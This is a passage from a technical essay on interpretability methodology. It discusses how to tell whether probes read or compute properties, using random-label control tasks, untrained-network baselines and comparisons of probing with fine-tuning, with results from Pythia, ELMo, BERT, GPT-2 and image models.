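Subject–verb agreement is a natural test for degree 2. If singular is −1 and plural is +1, a subject and verb agree when the product of their values is +1. This is exclusive or with the answers swapped. Lee and Kondor used Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to a subject and a verb, giving 60 scores. A second-stage probe then had to predict agreement from those scores alone. The subject and verb always came from different sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a sentence.

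They compared a linear second stage with a full quadratic one and with a quadratic probe restricted to rank 1, which multiplies two weighted sums of the scores together and adds a linear part. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen agreeing pair above a randomly chosen disagreeing one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
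|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The linear and rank-1 probes received the same 60 scores, so the gain of 16.8 to 20.0 points is good evidence that the extra product matters for this task. But those scores came from probes trained on grammatical labels. When Lee and Kondor used the raw activations of the two words instead, adding products between them beat a linear probe by only 2.6 to 8.7 points, and the best result was 0.723. So much of the success in the table depends on the first-stage probes having isolated useful properties such as grammatical number. Lee and Kondor also knew in advance that the answer to this task was a product. On combinations such as "a singular noun that is the subject", degree 2 added at most 2.0 points to a linear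 probe that already scored above 0.95, and degree 3 added at most 0.1 more.

### What the theorem leaves to the researcher

Lee and Kondor prove the affine relation only for the final representation, just before the output scores. Most probing happens at intermediate layers, where nonlinear computation follows, and two models with identical outputs could differ there in more complicated ways. They acknowledge this and suggest that other symmetries in the middle of a network may call for other families of probes. The theorem also concerns only which probes a family contains, and doesn't guarantee that training will find the matching one. For instance, a common penalty on large weights can favour different linear probes before and after a change of coordinates.

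The theorem assumes that probes are shallow, and its result depends largely on how it defines shallowness. An MLP of fixed width is also stable under affine maps, because its first layer can absorb the change: W(Gh + b) + c equals (WG)h + (Wb + c), which is another first layer of the same size. The theorem excludes such MLPs only because they don't form a linear space, since the sum of two networks with ten hidden units each may need twenty. Requiring a linear space is mathematically convenient, but it is hard to see why this requirement should decide whether a probe reads a property or computes it.

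The rank-1 quadratic probes from the agreement experiment don't form a linear space either, because adding two of them generally gives a quadratic of rank 2. At degree 2, the theorem selects the full quadratic family, which did worse on all three models. It had 1,830 quadratic terms to fit to 4,000 training pairs, and its AUROC was at least 0.995 on the training data but no more than 0.872 on new pairs.

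The theorem also does not limit the polynomial's degree. On a representation with 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe has 1,025 coefficients and a full quadratic one has 525,825, yet both count as shallow, as would a polynomial of degree 50. For any finite set of distinct representations, a polynomial of high enough degree can reproduce any labels, including random ones. Researchers who choose polynomial probes must therefore still test how much of a probe's success is memorisation.

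## Tests with random labels and untrained models

Researchers can measure how much a probe can memorise by training it on labels unrelated to the property of interest. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later used, in which each distinct word, or word type, is given a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever it appears. If "dog" is given the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang drew from 45 tags in proportion to how often the real ones occur, so that guessing common tags would work about equally well on the control task and on real part-of-speech tagging.

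Each word's tag is chosen at random, independently of the others, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can then label the same word correctly in new sentences, so memorisation raises accuracy even on held-out text. For words that never occurred in training, it can only guess. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

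Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo that takes context into account, using about 40,000 sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
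| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With default settings, the MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its advantage on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes anything about parts of speech that a linear probe misses, because the MLP's greater ability to memorise could explain it.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it learned a rule combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name.

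The control task measures what a probe can memorise. A probe that can memorise thousands of random tags may still rely on grammatical information when it is available, so low selectivity does not prove that the probe memorised the real task.

### Which limits on capacity worked

Cutting the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn real tagging than to memorise random tags. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped at the right strength, but Hewitt and Liang found no simple way to know that strength in advance.

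Dropout did not make the MLPs selective. It sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, and was the most popular way to regularise a probe at the time. As the table shows, the MLP memorised slightly better with dropout.

The results were less clear on a harder task, dependency edge prediction, where the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by multiplying their representations together through a weight matrix.

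| Probe | Real edges | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, dropout | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 |
| Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0% | 83.1% | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, dropout | 93.8% | 93.1% | 0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, weight decay | 90.5% | 84.3% | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 50 units | 92.8% | 89.8% | 3.0 |

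In their text, Hewitt and Liang attribute the selectivity of 16.7 to the bilinear probe without regularisation, but their table lists it under dropout. A later table gives 6.7 for the default probe, so the text is probably mistaken. Dropout thus helped the bilinear probe a great deal and failed only with MLPs.

They also conclude that ELMo may encode some syntax that a bilinear probe cannot extract, because the most accurate probes were MLPs even after tuning for selectivity. The table supports this only weakly. With weight decay, the bilinear probe beat the MLP with one hidden layer on both accuracy and selectivity. The MLP with two hidden layers was 1.8 points more accurate than that bilinear probe, but it was also better at memorising.

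### Linear probes can memorise too

The default linear probe gave 71.2% of words the correct random tag, so a linear probe can have a large capacity. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit every possible labelling of d + 1 points, provided that they are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). To see why, let yᵢ be the label of point xᵢ, either +1 or −1, and look for weights w and a bias b that satisfy

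w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every training example i

These equations have d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. With at most d + 1 examples in general position, the equations are independent and have a solution for any labels. A straight line can therefore split three points in a plane in any way, if the points are not all on one line. Exclusive or has four points in a plane, so this result does not cover it.

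Representations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples in general position. With 1,000 training examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways (about 10³⁰¹) to assign yes and no, and the probe can fit every one perfectly because it has 3,097 more parameters than there are examples. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence about the model. Even with 8,194 examples, or 2(d + 1) where d is the number of dimensions, there is still a one-half chance that a probe can fit random labels perfectly.

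Real studies fall well within this range. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe on 2,625 examples with 5,376 dimensions each. That is less than half the number of examples at which the guarantee ends.

This kind of memorisation shows up on held-out data. If the 1,000 labels are coin flips, a probe that fits them all will be right on about half of any new examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a well-known 2017 demonstration in which image networks fitted random labels almost perfectly in training but made many errors on test images. In *Before the Choice*, the score on one control rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 to 421 and 852 examples. A linear probe could have fitted any labels on all three training sets, so training accuracy could not have shown this improvement.

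Another remedy is to reduce the probe's dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the representations vary most. Keeping only k of them lowers the number of points the probe is guaranteed to be able to memorise from d + 1 to k + 1. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this with probes that detect whether a short text involves ambition. They had about 8,300 training examples, far more than an 80-dimensional probe could memorise.

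| Layer of Llama-3-8B | 20 dimensions | 40 | 80 | All 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

The small probes' accuracy is good evidence that a few directions carry much of the information. But the 11 points lost at layer 15 were not necessarily due to memorisation by the full probe, because PCA ignores the labels and may discard directions that matter for ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues describe a continuum between a probe learning a concept and a representation encoding it.

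Hewitt and Liang's rank limit instead makes the scores for all 45 tags depend on only 10 directions, which are learned during training. It would not restrict a yes-or-no probe, which already uses a single direction and can still fit d + 1 points.

A penalty on large weights limits memorisation without removing any dimensions. Suppose that every point has length at most R and the weights have length at most B, and leave out the bias for simplicity. Suppose also that, for every labelling of n points, such a probe can give each point a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so that yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1. Adding up these n conditions gives

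n ≤ w·Σ yᵢxᵢ ≤ B ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖

Averaged over all labellings, the squared length of Σ yᵢxᵢ is Σ ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR². For at least one labelling, then, its length is at most R√n. It follows that n ≤ BR√n, and therefore

n ≤ B²R²

The bound doesn't depend on d, so a probe with small weights can memorise only a limited number of labels with this margin, however many dimensions it reads. It can still use a direction that separates the classes widely.

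Such limits also matter when some labels are wrong. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) found that linear probes on frozen image networks can overfit noisy labels when they can use every direction. The paper recommends varying the number of PCA directions as a check, with a weight-penalized probe as the standard comparison.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

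Another test keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. If the probe does as well on the random network, the property can be decoded without training the network.

Linear probes can do well even on untrained networks. Alain and Bengio put probes throughout a small convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. Probe error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through the random layers, with the biggest improvement at the first ReLU. A random layer can help a linear probe because its units compute new nonlinear combinations of the inputs, often in more dimensions. A wide enough layer of ReLU units with random weights and biases will usually put the four inputs of the two-bit example in general position in three or more dimensions, so a linear probe can compute exclusive or from the untrained layer's outputs.

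On an easy task, a linear probe may score perfectly even before the model is trained. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) trained two small networks with hidden layers of 128 units to separate two classes of synthetic data. In all five trials with each network, linear probes scored 100% before training and after every pass through the data. A perfect score on either trained network is therefore not evidence of what it learned.

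Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with an untrained BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence in both directions. It had random weights but received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe for real tags scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer, and an MLP scored slightly higher on the untrained network (97.1% against 97.0%). The linear probe's selectivity, which also takes the control task into account, differed much more, at 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. Accuracy alone would have suggested that ELMo's training on context added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network rely more on recognising individual words. They cite a related 2018 finding by Zhang and Bowman that trained models clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had less training data.

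*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely test against random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The paper reports similar false positives from a BERT with random weights. A simple probe on its activations predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance in cross-validation.

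However, a probe can score above chance on a random network without a statistical accident, because random layers still pass on information about which words a text contains, and words predict sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says the harder cases are findings that are large relative to chance but not relative to a random network, which a correction for multiple comparisons won't remove. It recommends comparing a probe's score with scores from random networks of the same design, and reports that this eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block to help locate where a property becomes easier to decode, or use a partly trained checkpoint to help locate when.

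*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in individual dimensions of three recent language models, without training a probe, and repeated the search with random weights. The average score fell from 0.801 to 0.608 for Qwen 3.5-4B, from 0.763 to 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B and from 0.844 to 0.679 for Mistral 7B, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the remaining above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers. The effect for Qwen is 0.19 when measured against the random network and 0.30 when measured against chance.

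Untrained models are also useful where random tags for word types make no sense. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used a control task for part-of-speech tagging, but not for names, which can span several words, or for the topic of a news article, which belongs to the whole text. For names, they subtracted the score of a probe on a randomly reinitialised copy of each model. For topics, they compared the probes with an untrained BiLSTM. In Luganda, probes on some layers of the trained models scored below it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a baseline with no network, a classifier that uses only sequences of three to five characters from the text.

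### Whose memorisation does a control task measure?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that tests with random labels and tests with untrained models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method. They wanted to avoid a separate probe, so they turned each probing task into a question for GPT-2, an early open language model. The input contained a sentence followed by the word or phrase to classify, and GPT-2 had to predict a special token that stood for the correct label.

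To make this work, they put a trained prefix in front of the input. The prefix consists of vectors that training can adjust freely, so it need not correspond to actual words. For part-of-speech tagging it was as long as 200 tokens. GPT-2's parameters and the vectors for the new label tokens stayed frozen. But the prefix changes the activations that GPT-2 computes for the rest of the input, whereas an ordinary probe reads activations without affecting them.

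Li and colleagues compared the prefix with an MLP probe and a logistic probe, on real and random tags, and on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights:

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
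| Logistic probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Always the most common tag | 12.58% | 6.58% | 12.58% | 6.58% |

On the untrained model, the prefix does barely better than always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. On the trained model, however, it learns random tags better than the other two methods. Its selectivity on this control task is 19.8, the lowest of the three, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the logistic probe.

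Li and colleagues argue that accuracy on a control task depends on the model's representations as well as the probe. If it depended on the probe alone, a method should memorise random tags about equally well from any representation, but the prefix's accuracy falls from 74.48% with a trained GPT-2 to 7.66% with an untrained one. The other two methods also do worse with the untrained model. GPT-2's training didn't include the random tags, but it produced representations that make words easy to identify, which is most of what a probe needs to memorise the tags.

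The objection is sound, and Hewitt and Liang's own results support it. The same linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from ELMo's first contextual layer but only 65.2% from its second, although it was almost equally accurate on the real tags. They attribute this to word identity being easier to extract from the first of these layers. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, which matters when researchers compare models or layers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to measure decodability at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. By this measure, decodability can rise because words have become harder to identify, even if the probe's accuracy on the real task has not changed.

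With a trained GPT-2, the prefix learned an arbitrary assignment of tags to words, so it can learn a new task. The objection therefore doesn't show that the prefix merely extracts what GPT-2 already represents. The prefix's failure on the untrained model may mean only that random layers give it nothing useful to steer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix might learn the target task, and suggest that it may act like an adapter, a small trainable component inside a network. If so, its accuracy measures what GPT-2 can do with some adaptation, which is closer to what fine-tuning measures.

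### Controls on recent language models

Many recent studies shuffle the labels of individual examples instead of giving each word a fixed random label. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks more generally, as tasks that assign random labels to inputs. The difference matters because shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new examples, so even a probe that memorises all of them should score at chance on held-out data.

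*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shows this pattern clearly. Its probes classify the evidence available to a model that answers from retrieved documents into one of three states. Across 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels, where chance is one third. Shuffling the labels is a useful check for errors such as test labels leaking into training, but it reveals little about the probe's capacity.

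A shuffled-label test also cannot show whether a probe computes the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used an attention probe, which learns how to combine the representations of many tokens, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions. The probe was right 87.98% of the time, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe and 28.24% for an attention probe trained on random labels. The paper concludes that the attention probe reads out information rather than doing extra computation, but this does not follow from the results. The MLP probe in the two-bit example computed exclusive or itself, and it would also have fallen to chance on average with shuffled training labels. The large gap between the attention probe and the linear one does not show how much computation the attention probe did. Training the same probe on an untrained model, or on the input embeddings alone,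 would be a better test.

A control can still reveal a badly chosen score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes to predict an object's colour and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten. On one Llama model, the probe scored 0.824 with real labels, which would have counted as success, but 0.882 on the control. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can do well by listing the common ones without using anything specific to the object. Because of the control, the paper rejected the results for all six models it tested.

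The most informative controls preserve the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied small networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Some states are more common at certain positions, so the paper swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, which kept the frequencies at each position the same. With the swapped labels, probes did only as well as position alone would allow, while most probes with the real labels scored close to 100%.

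Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced a similar problem with larger models. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They copied the representation at each token of the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. A linear probe had to predict this label from the representation alone.

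Representations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well merely by estimating the position of a token. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls. The origin control gives every representation at the same position one fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among representations at the same position, so each position keeps its true success rate but nothing else predicts the label. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks:

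| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control is above 0.5, so the probes can partly predict where in a chain a representation came from. But the within-position control shows that using each position's success rate raises a probe only about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the real probes' performance. The weakest result was for Qwen on a causal judgement task, with an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control.

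Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all the representations from each question together, in either the training data or the test data. Representations from one chain resemble each other, so a probe trained on part of a chain might match the rest to it and predict that chain's most common label. They chose the strength of the weight penalty using further splits of the training data, so the test questions did not influence it.

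The within-position control also shuffles labels across questions, so it doesn't rule out one remaining shortcut. If some questions are easy enough that most of their representations recover the answer, a probe could do well by detecting easy questions, even ones it had never seen. It would score poorly on the control's shuffled labels and so appear selective, even if it couldn't tell which representations within a single chain recover the answer. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this shortcut directly, because it preserves each question's success rate.

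## The same model probed and fine-tuned on the same task

Controls such as random labels test a probe on cases where it should fail. Another check is to fine-tune the probed model on the same labels and compare its score with the probe's. Fine-tuning usually scores higher, for several possible reasons. The tuned model may compute something new from the original representation, or use parts of that representation that the probe did not read. It may also have learned the task from the labels, with little help from pretraining.

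### What the new labels teach

A model that scores 100% after fine-tuning may have had the ability already or learned it from the fine-tuning data. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations on eight reasoning tasks. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two leading language models at the time, which learn by filling in hidden words. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. In one task, the model reads a sentence that gives two people's ages and fills a blank with "younger" or "older".

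This task has the same form as pretraining, so the model can attempt it without further training. If it succeeds, the ability must come from pretraining. Failure is harder to interpret because the wording may be unfamiliar. Talmor and colleagues therefore also trained the model on between 62 and 4,000 examples and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. A model that needs only a few examples probably had most of the ability already. They summarised each learning curve by averaging the accuracies, giving more weight to the smaller training sets. Voita and Titov's online code similarly gives better scores for fast learning.

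Talmor and colleagues call this training fine-tuning, but they froze the representations and trained only the model's output head, an MLP with one hidden layer. Strictly speaking, the head is an MLP probe that starts from pretrained weights. The attribution problem therefore arises even when the representations stay fixed, and it gets worse when training can change the whole network.

Some controls remove the language from the task. One leaves only the two ages and the blank, and replaces the possible answers with the nonsense words "blah" and "ya". If a model learns this version as quickly as the original, it is learning mostly from the labels. Another control replaces only "age" and "than" with nonsense. The baseline is the same kind of head trained on fixed word vectors, without a pretrained language model.

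| Model | Before training | Weighted average | Best after training | Average loss without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98% | 98% | 100% | 51 points |
| BERT-large, whole-word version | 70% | 82% | 100% | 15 points |
| RoBERTa-base | 68% | 75% | 91% | 25 points |
| BERT-large | 50% | 52% | 57% | 0 points |
| Word vectors only | 49% | 58% | 79% | 0 points |

RoBERTa-large and the whole-word version of BERT, which was pretrained with entire words hidden, both reached 100%, but for different reasons. RoBERTa-large could already compare ages before training on the task, and without the sentence it did no better than guessing. The whole-word BERT started at 70% and lost only 15 points on average without the sentence, so training the head probably accounts for much of its final score. The head on plain word vectors reached 79%, well above the same head on ordinary BERT-large,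 so a respectable score doesn't require a pretrained language model.

Memorising pairs of ages could not explain these results, because the training ages ran from 43 to 120 and the test ages from 15 to 38. RoBERTa-large compared ages almost perfectly between 15 and 105 but failed badly outside that range. On four of the eight tasks, every model did poorly compared with the controls.

### Useful parameters where probes fail

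In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) asked which of BERT's twelve pretrained layers make fine-tuning easier. They kept the pretrained weights of the first k layers, gave all later layers random weights, and then fine-tuned the whole network, so only the starting weights differed between runs. They also trained a linear probe at each layer of the original model, on the average of that layer's token representations. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is acceptable English.

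On all three tasks, the probes were close to chance throughout the first six layers. Yet keeping these layers and randomising the rest greatly improved accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with randomising every layer.

This is possible because fine-tuning starts from a layer's parameters, which determine what the layer computes for any input and how its output can change. A probe uses only the layer's current output. For instance, a linear probe cannot compute exclusive or from the copied bits in the two-bit example, but a new layer above them can learn to. BERT's early layers may likewise produce features that later layers can be trained to combine.

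A linear probe can also fail when the parameters are very close to useful values. Suppose that both units of the two-bit encoder compute ReLU(a + b), and call their outputs p and q. The representation is (0,0), (1,1) or (2,2), depending on how many bits are 1. These points lie on a straight line with the "yes" case in the middle, so no linear probe can separate it from the other two. If fine-tuning changes only the second unit's bias, lowering it by 0.1, q becomes 0, 0.9 or 1.9. The score 19p − 20q is then 0, 1 or 0, so a linear head can get every case right.

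How well probe scores predict the benefit of keeping each layer also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Tamkin and colleagues used 500, 5,000 and, for two of the tasks, 50,000 examples. With 500, the benefit followed the probe scores fairly closely. With more data, early layers mattered more and the probe scores became a poor guide. They suggest that the network can learn substitutes for its middle and later layers when it has enough data, but otherwise depends on what those layers already compute. Fine-tuning on very little data may therefore resemble probing.

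Shuffling the order of the pretrained layers before fine-tuning reduced average accuracy to only slightly above that of a randomly initialised network. Much of a layer's value therefore depends on receiving the kind of input it learned to process. Randomising a single layer, however, usually did little harm. Each BERT layer adds a correction to its input, so the model can learn during fine-tuning to bypass one that doesn't help.

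The near-chance probe scores on film reviews are surprising, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an above-chance result from a random BERT. Tamkin and colleagues list a single default learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for fine-tuning BERT but low for a new linear classifier. Better-trained probes might have found more in the early layers. The shuffling result and the benefit of keeping the early parameters do not depend on the probes.

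### When the probe wins

Fine-tuning changes a model to suit its training examples, which can lower its accuracy on test data of a different kind. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probes on pretrained image models in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They tested both on familiar data (new examples from the same source as the training data) and on shifted data (examples from elsewhere). For instance, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings, or trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

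| Training data | Familiar: tuned | Familiar: probe | Shifted test data | Shifted: tuned | Shifted: probe | Shifted: probe, then tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 97.3% | 91.8% | STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 97.3% | 91.8% | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Living-17, animals | 97.1% | 96.5% | Other subtypes of the animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
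| DomainNet, sketches | 84.5% | 89.4% | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America | 56.5% | 49.1% | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average over all datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | Ten shifted datasets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The probe did better on eight of the ten shifted datasets, but the size of its lead varied widely. The average lead of 6.9 points comes mostly from DomainNet and two difficult variants of ImageNet, where the probe led by 18 to 24 points. On four of the other five datasets where it won, the lead was less than 5 points.

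Kumar and colleagues explain the losses with a simple linear model. An encoder B turns an input x into features Bx, and a head v turns these into a prediction, v·Bx. With squared error, the gradient for B on one training example is

2 (v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

If a direction z is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀz = 0 and the gradient cannot change Bz. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features for the training directions but not for the perpendicular ones. The same head is applied to both, so as it adapts to the changed features, it no longer suits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

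The effect appears even with two inputs and one feature. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already produced exactly this feature. The training data contain only the input (1,0), whose answer is 1. A linear probe fits this data only with weight v = 1, which is also correct for (0,1).

Fine-tuning can change both the head v and the feature's weight b on x₁, which starts at 1. The weight on x₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. To fit the training example, fine-tuning needs only vb = 1, which many pairs of values satisfy. Which pair it reaches depends on where the head starts. With very small steps, both parameters follow their gradients:

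dv/dt = −2(vb − 1)b

db/dt = −2(vb − 1)v

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, so v² − b² stays constant during training. Together with vb = 1, this determines the result:

| Head at the start | Final v | Final b | Prediction for (1,0) | Prediction for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1, from a linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
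| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

Both answers should be 1. All three runs fit the training data perfectly, but only the run that starts from the probe's head gives the right answer on the shifted input. Stopping early does not help, because a head that starts at 0 rises towards 0.79 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the training inputs leave some directions uncovered, then under mild conditions fine-tuning from a random head has some error on shifted data at every step, while a linear probe has none.

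One remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole model, using the probe as the starting head. Since this head already fits reasonably well, the early gradients are smaller and the encoder changes less. The combined method averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, higher than either probing or fine-tuning alone.

Other measurements support parts of the explanation. Fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe, even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the best stopping point, which would be cheating in practice. On Living-17, probing before fine-tuning reduced the average movement of the features to less than a tenth of its size under ordinary fine-tuning. The linear theory predicts no movement in directions that the training data do not cover. But ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of shifted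 images nearly as much as those of familiar images (0.0167 and 0.0188), so most of what changes in a real network must affect both kinds of image.

The probe's advantage also depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker version of the pretrained model, fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on the shifted Living-17 images too, by 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning was also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small because its creators collected the images in nearly the same way as those in CIFAR-10.

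### Rankings that depend on how much is tuned

If fine-tuning improved every model by a similar amount, a probe would still show which of two models is better to fine-tune. Image models provided a clear counterexample in 2021. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained an encoder by hiding 75% of the patches in each image. A second network, the decoder, had to reconstruct the missing pixels from the encoder's output, and He and colleagues discarded it after pretraining. They then used ImageNet's labels to train classifiers on top of an encoder with 24 blocks, tuning different amounts of it:

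| What training may change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 73.5% |
| Also the MLP half of the last block | 79.1% |
| Also the whole last block | 81.0% |
| Everything | 84.9% |

Tuning half of the last block, its MLP, closes about half of the gap between probing and full fine-tuning. He and colleagues point out that this is essentially training an MLP head. Everything below that MLP stays frozen, so it is also an MLP probe that reads a slightly earlier representation and starts from pretrained weights. Closing this half of the gap therefore requires only some nonlinear computation after the earlier features, without changing the features themselves. Similarly, tuning the last four blocks amounts to training a very large probe on the output of block 20.

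The attribution problem also applies to the 84.9%. With a carefully chosen training method, the same architecture reached 82.5% from random weights, using only ImageNet's more than one million labelled images. Pretraining therefore added only 2.4 points, though it also cut supervised training from 200 passes through the data to 50.

MoCo v3, a contrastive model, learns to give similar representations to differently altered copies of the same image. With a linear probe, it scored 77.6%, higher than the masked autoencoder. When He and colleagues fine-tuned one or more blocks, the masked autoencoder scored higher every time, by 2.6 points with four blocks. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) reports a similar reversal. MoCo v3 beat that paper's model with a linear probe but scored 3.8 points lower when one block was also fine-tuned.

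The depth of the discarded decoder helps explain why the two measures differ:

| Decoder blocks used in pretraining | Linear probe | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| 12 | 73.3% | 84.4% |

If the decoder is shallow, the encoder's last layers have to specialise in reconstructing pixels, which makes their output less suitable for recognising objects. A deeper decoder takes over that work. Fine-tuning can adapt the last layers back to recognition, so the decoder's depth hardly affects the fine-tuned score. Probing leaves those layers unchanged, so a deeper decoder raises the probe's score by 8 points. A low probe score at the end of a network may therefore reflect what the last few layers are specialised for, and is weak evidence about the layers below.

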